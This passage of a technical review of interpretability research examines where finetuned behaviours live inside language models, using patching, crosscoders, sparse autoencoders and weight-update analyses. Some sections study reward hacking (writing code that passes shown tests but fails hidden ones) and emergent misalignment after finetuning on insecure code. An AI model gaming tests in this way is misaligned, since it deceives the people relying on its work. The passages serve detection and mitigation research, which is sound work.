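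When training was confined to one of ten blocks of layers in the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a test of toxic language rose from 45.0% for the first block to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. The worst place to confine training was therefore the last layers, where unrestricted training changes the attention weights most.

The margin over ordinary LoRA may be somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of several choices on the same test. More fundamentally, the experiment shows where a model can learn a task when most of its layers are frozen, and the learning may happen elsewhere when all the layers are free to change. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with facts, which a model could store in many more layers than it actually used.

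### Patching at the tokens of the prompt

The best evidence that the middle layers carry finetuned behaviour comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They finetuned models under a fixed system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) and tested whether the new behaviour also appeared under other prompts. One behaviour was reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the tests shown in the prompt but fails hidden ones.

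To locate reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, one experiment replaced the finetuned model's residual stream at a single layer with that of the model before finetuning. The patch was applied only while the model read the prompt, and covered either the system prompt and the markers that open the user's turn, or the markers that open the assistant's reply. Patching any of layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left reward hacking intact, while patching layers from about 11 to 19 reduced it. In a model finetuned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", patching the reply markers at layer 16 lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

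Patching the system prompt had a larger effect than patching the reply markers when the behaviour appeared mostly under its training prompt. The reverse was true when the behaviour appeared under many prompts. This held for both reward hacking and a harmless habit of mentioning goblins.

The peak is probably in the middle because the finetuned layers after an early patch can recreate the difference. By layer 20, a patch can be too late because the reply tokens may already have received the relevant information from the prompt at earlier layers. In the middle layers, the difference exists but still has to be passed on to the reply. This explanation applies only to the prompt, but the finetuned weights in every layer also process the reply tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that late layers are unimportant for the reply.

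Other studies that patched between a base model and its finetuned version found that different depths mattered. Ustaomeroglu and Qu put base activations at the prompt tokens into a model whose misalignment had returned despite their penalty. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) notes that this reduced misalignment most at earlier layers. *KV-Cache Patching* itself found that the finetuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to produce conventions and dispositions in an unmodified base model. New capabilities mostly required the finetuned weights while the model was writing its answer, so a search restricted to the prompt would miss much of what those capabilities depend on.

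*Represented but misread* (2026) ran the same kind of test on textbook summaries at 12 layers in two models. In OLMo 2, swapping the activations at the tokens of the text transferred none of the difference between the base model and its instruction-tuned version at any layer. In Apertus, swaps in parts of the lower half of the network transferred between 22% and 64% of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. Swaps from layer 14 onward transferred none of it.

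In the same study, patching the finetuned Apertus model's activations from the tokens after the text into the base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.48. The finetuned model's own score was only −0.04. A mixture of two models can therefore behave in a way that neither does by itself, so in any patch of this kind, a large effect at some layer may come partly from the mismatch between the models.

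### Neurons that were late before finetuning

A feature can also sit in a late layer simply because the base model had similar features there. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, looked for the individual MLP neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. They ranked the neurons of base and instruction-tuned models in the same way and recorded where the top 200 were:

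| Share of the top 200 in the last three layers | Base model | Finetuned model | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | 82% | 87% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (36 layers) | 72.5% | 58% | 8% |

The neurons are more concentrated in the late layers of the finetuned Qwen than in those of the finetuned Llama. Qwen's last three layers contain a smaller share of the neurons than Llama's, but three layers are a much smaller part of Qwen. Those layers have about seven times as many of the neurons as they would under an even spread, compared with between four and five times as many for Llama's. The last quarter of the layers contains 95% of the neurons in the finetuned Qwen and 90% in the finetuned Llama.

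Finetuning can't have caused this concentration, since the base models already have it. The concentration isn't specific to refusal either. Herring and colleagues found much the same pattern for neurons that respond to questions about capital cities and for neurons involved in subject-verb agreement.

Finetuning replaced most of the individual refusal neurons. Only 17 of the 200 in Llama and 28 of the 200 in Qwen were the same before and after. That is still more overlap than chance would predict, since two random sets of 200 from the 24,576 neurons in Llama's last three layers would share only one or two.

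The ranking itself probably favours late layers. It uses the raw difference in activation, which favours any layer with large activations. It also uses only the last token of the prompt, where late layers compute the first word of the reply.

### Why studies of the same question disagree

| What the researchers measured | At which tokens | Where it was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention weights, OLMo 2 | none needed | last layers |
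| Change in activations (CKA), four models | all tokens | last tenth of the layers |
| EAP scores, the same four models | all tokens | a few layers, depending on model and task |
| Effect of patching one layer, Qwen3-4B | prompt only | layers 11 to 19 of 36 |
| Differences between neurons, Llama and Qwen | last token of the prompt | last three layers |

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. As in the cake example, differences in the residual stream can grow with depth even if no late layer has changed. The last layers also turn the stream into a prediction of the next token, so finetuning that changes the prediction has to show up there in some form. Neurons and edges belong to particular layers, so earlier changes don't carry over to them in the same way, though their values still depend on what earlier layers wrote.

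Steering is biased in the other direction, toward early layers, because a vector added early passes through more layers that can amplify it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered the sentiment of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Probes were most accurate at layers 8 to 11, but steering changed the share of positive texts more at layers 5 to 7 (74 percentage points) than at layers 9 to 11 (60 points). The effect at the later layers was still large.

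A small change to the measure can move the apparent location of a finetuned behaviour from late layers to middle ones. When Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated their medical experiment in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, ordinary CKA was lowest at the last layer in all three. A few dimensions with very large values dominated this result. When they rescaled every dimension to the same variance, the minimum moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, but stayed at the last layer in Qwen 2.5 14B. The same correction might also change the late drops in the OLMo 2 and EAP studies.

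Layer 15 of Qwen3-4B falls within layers 11 to 19, where patching worked best in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which tested a differently finetuned model of the same type and size. Patching layer 15 produced several garbled answers, so Ciaperoni and colleagues patched layer 13, which had the next-lowest value. This brought the model's medical advice close to its original level of safety, even though more than half of the finetuned layers come after layer 13.

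## Other structural marks and their stability across repeated runs

Neither a latent's relative decoder norm nor the amount of change in a layer reliably predicts causal importance. Researchers can read several other properties directly from a dictionary or a model's weights, and any that did predict it would spare them thousands of ablations.

### Decoder length, similarity and firing rate

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) looked for such a property in ordinary single-model SAEs. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 200 general texts. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each of an SAE's 16,384 latents affected the model's output, and called the top 2% (328 latents) causal.

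Neither the length of the decoder vector nor its average cosine with the other decoder vectors separated the causal latents from the control latents at any dictionary size. However, the controls are described as "magnitude-matched", and if this means they were matched on decoder length, no difference in length could appear.

This comparison bears only on absolute norm, which carries little information by itself, and not on the relative norm between two models.

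The result also depends on how causal importance is measured. On a sample of latents, the attribution scores agreed well with exact activation patching (rank correlation 0.84) but poorly with ablation (0.36 for ablation to zero and 0.19 for ablation to the average value). The 0.19 is not clearly different from zero. Selecting latents by ablation might therefore have given a different set, with different decoder vectors.

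Sarkar and Deka compared 20 SAEs of four types and found that firing rate predicted causal importance, but in opposite directions depending on the type. Latents that fired more often were more likely to be causal in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token (rank correlation 0.74), but less likely to be causal in the three types that use a sparsity penalty instead (−0.10 to −0.70). A rule based on firing rate would therefore fail if someone trained a different kind of SAE on the same model.

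Fixed properties of a latent can also predict its importance only to a limited extent, because importance depends on the task. Marks and colleagues had identified 56 latents for subject-verb agreement in one layer of Pythia-70M. When Sarkar and Deka computed attribution scores on subject-verb agreement prompts, 55 of the 56 were in the top 5%. With scores from general text, they recovered only about 4% of the 56.

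### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Finetuning also leaves marks in the weights themselves. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after finetuning and measured update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / total number of weights)

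Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised finetuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. A weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes don't identify a particular layer. The changed weights are also numerous, making up 23% (about 1.6 billion) of the weights in one model with 7 billion parameters. But the set was partly repeatable. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model with two random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

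To test whether these weights were enough, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed in the first run. With one preference method, the average test score was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training, and 94% of the weights ended up the same in both runs. A reinforcement learning method gave similar results.

This intervention on training shows that the model can learn the task without changing the other weights, but not which of the changed weights the behaviour depends on. Undoing all the changes would restore the original model, so a useful test would have to undo only some of them and compare the result with undoing a random selection of the same size.

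Sparse weight updates also occur outside reinforcement learning. Supervised finetuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas preference optimisation on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

Rounding also contributes. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a single update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, or about 1/26 of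 the change needed. Training often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, but the stored weight changes only if enough steps push it in the same direction.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the learning rate matters, since most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised it. They also replaced the fixed cut-off of 0.00001 with one that scales with the size of each weight, as bfloat16's rounding does. With this cut-off, on a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised finetuning left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged.

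Rounding alone doesn't explain why different runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data and, in some cases, with different algorithms. In the layer they report, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues then rotated the weight matrices in two layers of another model without changing its outputs, and trained it again. In the rotated layers, the overlap in changed weights with an ordinary run fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the original weights determines where the changes appear. The result also means that which weights change depends on the coordinates used to express the model, and not only on what it computes.

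Two runs may change the same weights in different directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights but are perpendicular. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning and found them almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. It also found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly.

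### Intruder dimensions after LoRA

LoRA leaves a different mark. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple terms, its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and outputs the result along another direction u. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that finetuning with LoRA often adds strong terms, called intruder dimensions, whose directions are unlike any in the original matrix. In the paper's main analysis, a term counts as an intruder if it is among the ten strongest in the finetuned matrix and its u has a low cosine similarity with every u in the original.

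Finetuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA produced many intruders at ranks up to 256. Full finetuning produced almost none, as did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. The random seed used to initialise LoRA did not affect this structure.

Next, they multiplied the strength of the top intruder in each matrix by a factor λ:

W_new = W_finetuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

In a Llama model finetuned on mathematics, reducing the top intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the forgetting, the damage finetuning had done to the model's other abilities. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened original terms of similar strength as a control, forgetting got worse.

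The intervention linked the mark to behaviour, but mainly to a side effect of finetuning. The most conspicuous new direction in the weights is therefore probably not the learned skill. However, the highlighted results come from weakening intruders, so the skill may still need them at lower strength.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when intruders should appear. They write LoRA's correction as γBA, where γ is a scaling factor, and predict an intruder when its strongest term exceeds a threshold θ̄, calculated from the singular values of the original matrix:

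γσ₁(BA) > θ̄

This explains why full finetuning rarely produces intruders. In two models, full finetuning spread the update over hundreds of directions, and the strongest new direction was typically less than 1% of the threshold.

The formula's predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases. Using each finetuned model's median threshold for all its matrices would have done about as well, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds first, which the formula doesn't. The formula also distinguished matrices with intruders from those without fairly well, ranking a matrix that had one above a matrix that didn't 89% of the time on average.

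The thresholds were reproducible. When Xie and Alanwar retrained two of the models with other random seeds, the rankings of the matrices had correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. But halving the learning rate in Mistral 7B reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 64.6% to 68.8%, a difference within the margin of error, which is further evidence that most intruders aren't needed for the skill.

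They also tested the link to forgetting by strengthening LoRA's corrections in some of the matrices. In Mistral, doubling the corrections in matrices above the threshold raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 9,340. An equally large change in the other matrices raised it to only 39. In Qwen and Llama, changing the matrices above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as changing the others, so Mistral may be an extreme case.

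*VeFA* (2025) found that a layer in RoBERTa-large could have a moderate number of intruders that carried a substantial part of the update, or the reverse, so counting intruders isn't enough to find the layers where they matter most. For matrices that write to the residual stream, u lies in the same space as a crosscoder's decoder vectors. Researchers could therefore check whether the latents with the highest relative norms after LoRA point along intruders. If they do, that would link those latents to forgetting.

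### Important latents that do not recur

In many models, the latents that seem most important are the least likely to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point, even though a feature that matters to the model should reappear.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of ten models, changing only the random seed. They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. They counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

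| Model | Variance along one direction | Top 50 that recur | All latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 39.5% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 87% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 92% | 58% |

The top 50 latents recurred less often than latents in general in seven of the ten models, but more often in the two Gemma models.

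Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values that occur in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values are so large that most of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single direction. An SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (6, 0). One latent with decoder vector (1, 0) and value 6 reproduces it. So do two latents with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and values of 5:

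5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6, 0)

The sideways parts, 0.8 and −0.8 here, can point almost anywhere in a space with thousands of dimensions as long as they cancel, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of sideways parts. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves (3, −4), with a sideways error of 4 that is no longer cancelled. The latent therefore appears very important, although it exists only because of how the SAE divided up the direction.

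The experiments support this explanation. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution caused 88 to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole contribution. A penalty on latent values favours the single latent in the example, because the penalty is 6 for the single latent and 10 for the pair. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of top latents that recur from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

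The type of ablation matters too. Delisle and Tan changed an active latent to another of its usual positive values instead of setting it to zero. Of the latents that ranked highest by this measure, 83% recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

The main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 then recurred. For an existing SAE, leaving out the few latents aligned with that direction (at most 4% of the dictionary) worked about as well. Excluding the first token of each text is simpler, but it isn't enough in every model. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

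The corrected rankings were also better for controlling a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With latents from the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they left out the aligned latents, it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. These rates are low, but the original rankings, which were based on general damage, had missed every useful latent in those models.

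Crosscoders can also learn different latents across repeated runs. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including a pair from two pretraining checkpoints. Only 2–4% of the 50 latents that mattered most for reconstruction recurred across runs. Removing the dominant direction from both activations in each pair raised this to 83–93%.

Both models in a pair have massive activations, so ranking by relative norm wouldn't necessarily favour these latents. But if finetuning made those activations 10% larger, a latent that pointed along them would have a relative norm of about 0.524. That could put it near the top of the ranking after narrow finetuning, since the most extreme latent Kassem and colleagues describe had a relative norm of 0.525. Their best latents had recognisable effects on the subject of the finetuning, so larger massive activations are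 unlikely to explain those latents, but could explain some of the ones that had no effect.

Stability across seeds is therefore a useful check, but Fujisawa and Kondo's latents showed that it can't replace a causal test. A latent's failure to recur also doesn't mean that the underlying structure is missing. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which individual latents often changed between seeds while the spaces they spanned together stayed largely the same.

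### Feature splitting

The size of the dictionary also affects which latents appear. In a small dictionary, a single "baking" latent may have to cover cakes, bread and pizza. A larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for each food, whose decoder vector combines the general baking direction with details specific to that food. This is called feature splitting, and it improves the reconstruction without using more active latents per token, because one specific latent can replace a general latent and a correction.

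Splitting makes the number of causal latents hard to interpret. If a study counts a latent as causal when removing it changes at least 5% of a model's answers, and removing the baking latent changes 12%, the small dictionary has one causal latent. A larger dictionary might split that latent into three. The count would then be zero if removing each one changed 4% of answers, or three if each changed 6%, although the model is the same.

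Sarkar and Deka applied the threshold from the smallest Gemma 2 2B dictionary to larger ones with about the same number of active latents per token. The count fell from 328 to 171 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, then rose to 1,427 at about a million. They attribute the drop to splitting, but they hadn't saved the decoder vectors needed to test this properly.

The number of active latents can matter even more. In another set of SAEs for the same layer, where this number varied with dictionary size, the count reached 28,801. The layer has only 2,304 dimensions, so many of these latents must overlap in direction.

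Splitting can also change a feature's relative decoder norm. Suppose the finetuned model has the baking feature at strength 1 on 60 tokens about bread and 40 about cakes, while the base model has it only on the bread tokens. A single latent for all 100 tokens would have a decoder length of 1 for the finetuned model and 0.6 for the base model, giving a relative norm of 1/1.6, or 0.625. If a larger dictionary splits it into a bread latent and a cake latent, their relative norms would be 0.5 and 1. A range of 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore include the causal latent in the small dictionary but neither of its replacements in the larger one.

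Kassem and colleagues' dominant latents split in a larger dictionary, so this could easily happen in practice. Researchers could compare dictionaries of different sizes by grouping latents with similar decoder vectors and ablating each group as a whole. The measured effect would then depend less on how finely the dictionary divides a feature, although the norms within a group could still differ widely.

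## Whether location carries over across model families, sizes and training methods

Suppose an auditor has found the latent behind the false baking belief in a Llama model, and now has to examine a Gemma model that may have learned the same thing. If someone says that the first result "generalises", they could mean any of five claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The same search procedure finds a causally important feature in the new model.
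2. That feature lies at a similar relative depth.
3. It lies in the same range of relative decoder norm.
4. It points in an equivalent direction, once someone has translated between the two activation spaces.
5. The old feature itself, translated into the new model, changes the behaviour there.

Evidence for one of these kinds of similarity is seldom evidence for the others. Two models' important features can sit at the same depth and have nothing else in common, and a feature translated from one model can work in another that normally uses a different direction.

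### The same procedure in a new model

The weakest claim, that causally important features can be found in more than one model family, has the best support. Delta-Crosscoder found causal latents in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and Vetter and colleagues found persona latents in the same three families. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, added a fourth family with a much simpler method.

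Syed finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B with LoRA on the same 6,000 or so examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the models often put code into answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Syed ran each model on 115 such questions before and after finetuning, averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. Subtracting it from the finetuned model gave these results:

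| Answers containing code, out of 115 | Without steering | With the direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 55 | 17 |

In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length had almost no effect. In Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed used. Adding the direction to the base models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and didn't raise it in the others. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour but can't produce much of it alone. Whether an answer contains code is also a narrow measure of misalignment.

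As a further control, Syed finetuned Qwen on secure code, and reports that the resulting direction did not separate that model from its base (effect size 0.0). This is hard to believe, because two sets of activations always differ along the line that joins their averages unless the averages are identical. An effect size of zero would therefore mean that training on secure code had not changed the average activations at that token. Perhaps the finetuned weights were not switched on when Syed recorded the activations.

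### Relative depth

All four of Syed's directions come from the last layer, but this may not mean that the features share a location. Syed chose the layer where the two sets of activations were easiest to tell apart, and differences in the residual stream tend to grow with depth wherever they start.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) chose where to steer by measuring the effect at different layers. They steered the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B towards emergent misalignment one layer at a time. This worked from layer 12 to layer 31 of 48, and best near the middle, where up to half of the answers were misaligned. They ran this test on only one model, so it doesn't show whether other models have the same range.

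*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compared directions for ten properties, such as refusal, sentiment and toxicity, in five chat models from different families. The chosen layers were at 3/8 of the depth in Llama 3.1 8B, 4/8 in Mistral 7B and Phi-4, 5/8 in Gemma 2 9B and 6/8 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Kim and Han picked each layer from seven candidates to make the families look as similar as possible, so the choice is not independent evidence of a shared depth. The choice also made little difference, since using 5/8 in every model identified the properties slightly better on average.

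The training method can change where a feature appears to sit within a single model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B with six methods for learning from preferences. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of answers, and KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. They then trained a probe at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. In Llama, which has 28 layers, the best layer was 11 before training and after PPO or SimPO, 13 after DPO or GRPO, 24 after KTO and 25 after ORPO. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the best layer stayed between 20 and 25.

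These results are about what a probe can decode. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some causal evidence for the middle layers. The paper scored attention heads by how much they combine information instead of just passing it on, and found the highest scores in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In Gemma 3 12B, removing high-scoring heads damaged reasoning more than removing random ones. But this evidence is about reasoning in general, not something a particular finetuning run added. For changes due to finetuning, the activation swaps in *Represented but misread* gave different results in its two model families.

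### Norm ranges and fitted cut-offs

Sinha and colleagues also trained a crosscoder for each of their 18 combinations of model and method, comparing the model before and after preference training. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to each crosscoder's relative decoder norms and used the fit to divide the latents into base-only, shared and "aligned-only", so the cut-offs can differ from run to run.

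In 17 of the 18 runs, aligned-only begins at 0.50. This is an extraordinarily low threshold, since any latent with a slightly longer vector in the trained model passes it. The exception is Llama after ORPO, where it begins at 0.78. The ratio column gives how many times as long the finetuned model's vector has to be:

| Study | Cut-off for latents specific to the finetuned model | Length ratio needed |
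|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, 17 runs | relative norm 0.50 | 1 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Llama after ORPO | relative norm 0.78 | 3.6 |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ of 0.9 | 5 |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | relative norm 0.95 | 19 |

The aligned-only label covers relative norms from 0.50 to 1 in Llama after DPO, but from 0.78 to 1 in Llama after ORPO. A latent with a relative norm of 0.525, like the most extreme one that Kassem and colleagues describe, would therefore be aligned-only in the first model and shared in the second. Even if steering showed that aligned-only latents were important in both models, the important latents could have quite different norms. A difference in the number of aligned-only latents could also come from the different cut-offs rather than the training.

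The fits look unreliable. The cut-off for base-only latents is exactly 0.40 in all 18 runs, which suggests a preset limit rather than an estimate. In the 17 runs with a cut-off of 0.50, the upper limit of the band for unchanged shared latents is below its lower limit, so no latent can fall inside it. Between 94% and 97% of the latents in each dictionary were also dead, which leaves roughly 800 to 1,200 live latents out of 24,576 in the Llama crosscoders. If the fit included the dead latents, they probably created much of the peak near 0.5, because their two decoder vectors start out equally long.

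The one run with a high cut-off, Llama trained with ORPO, is also the one where training did the most damage. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. ORPO's learning rate was ten times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for DPO, SimPO and KTO, which hardly changed the scores. Syed's LoRA training used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Some of the apparent differences between methods may therefore just reflect how much each one changed the model.

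With that caution, the patterns varied by architecture. Qwen3-4B had more aligned-only latents than the other two models, while SmolLM3-3B kept most of its original features. In Llama and Qwen, ORPO strongly suppressed a latent that Sinha and colleagues tracked, but not the corresponding one in SmolLM. DPO and ORPO also made preferences harder to decode in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. Sinha and colleagues did no ablation or steering, and they describe their findings as evidence of change in the representations, not of what causes the behaviour. The findings therefore don't show which part of the norm scale contains the important latents in any of the 18 runs.

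Fixed cut-offs would not solve the problem, because larger activations can shift a model's whole distribution, as in Gemma's chat model. It would be better to publish the raw norms and measure each latent's distance from the centre against a harmless comparison, such as the same model finetuned on ordinary text. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar kind of rescaling. It trained a classifier on simple statistics of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, and the classifier could predict which latents would recur across random seeds in larger Pythia models. The classifier also worked in GPT-2 small, but only after the statistics were standardised on that model. It predicts stability, and no equivalent rule exists yet for causal importance.

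### One direction in many finetunes

The evidence for a shared direction is much stronger within a single model. Soligo and colleagues finetuned Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice using nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, each a learned correction to one weight matrix. They took the difference between the model's average activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones. Removing this single direction from the activations reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%.

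They then removed the same direction from a different finetune of the same model, trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports with 336 adapters of rank 32. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, so the direction still accounted for most of the behaviour even though the data, the number of adapters and their rank had all changed. But both finetunes started from the same weights, so the direction didn't have to be translated between activation spaces. Soligo and colleagues take the result as a sign that finetuning uses directions the chat model already had, which fits the work on persona latents.

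More than one direction can make the model misaligned. A single rank-1 adapter is enough, and it can add only one vector to the residual stream, at a strength that varies by token. This vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the averaged direction at the same layer. Random vectors in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014, so the adapter's vector and the averaged direction are almost unrelated by this measure.

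Soligo and colleagues found support for two explanations. One is that both vectors share a small component, mixed with a lot of irrelevant material. Removing the averaged direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, compared with 76% when they removed it from all the activations at that layer. If the cosine in that model was also about 0.04, the removed part made up only 0.16% of the vector's squared length (0.04² = 0.0016), so a 30% drop is surprisingly large. The other explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into similar outputs. When they steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations reached a cosine of 0.42 with each other, much higher than for random vectors.

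The cosine between two features at one layer can therefore badly underestimate how similar their effects are, and it can also overestimate the similarity. For example, a direction calculated only from aligned and misaligned answers about gender made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist, although the topic-specific directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction.

### Reusing a base model's dictionary

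If finetuning leaves most directions in place, an SAE trained on the base model should still work on the finetuned one. Sometimes it does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this on Mistral 7B finetuned on mathematics and on Gemma 2B (the first generation) finetuned on Python code:

| | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
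| Cosine between base and finetuned activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained, finetuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Extra prediction loss from using the SAE, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Extra prediction loss, finetuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |

A variance explained of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than 11 times the variance of the activations, so guessing the average would have been far better. But the Gemma model had been trained for chat before it was trained on code, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that base SAEs fail on that chat model, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Python is harder to transfer to than mathematics, or that transfer is a problem for Gemma models in general. Galichin and colleagues had much more success with newer Gemma models.

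Depth makes a difference too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained directly on it. The exception was layer 27, the deepest layer tested.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing the small part that drives the new behaviour, so good reconstruction is not a causal test. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) ran a causal test on Qwen 2.5 7B finetuned on mathematics, setting to zero the latents whose values had shifted the most and measuring accuracy. It concluded that finetuning mainly affects a small subset of latents tied to particular abilities.

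### Comparing directions between families

Llama and Gemma vectors don't share coordinates, so Kim and Han described each direction by its relation to a fixed set of 300 short prompts, which they call anchors. They ran the anchors through every model, subtracted the model's average anchor activation from each anchor's activation, and took the direction's cosine with each result. This gives a list of 300 numbers for each direction, which can be compared across models even when their activations differ in size.

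For the same property, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma's average similarity to those four was only 0.19, ranging from about 0.62 for mathematics to slightly below zero for factual and scientific questions. A classifier was trained to identify which of ten properties a prompt had, using every family except the one it was tested on. It was right 80 to 86% of the time for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 16% of the time for Gemma, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

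Some of this agreement probably comes from the texts rather than the behaviour. The toxicity direction, for instance, is the difference between toxic comments and news articles, which also differ in style and subject. Kim and Han added six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and saw the same clusters, so the pattern does not seem to depend on size within that range. They only plotted these models' directions and did not steer the models.

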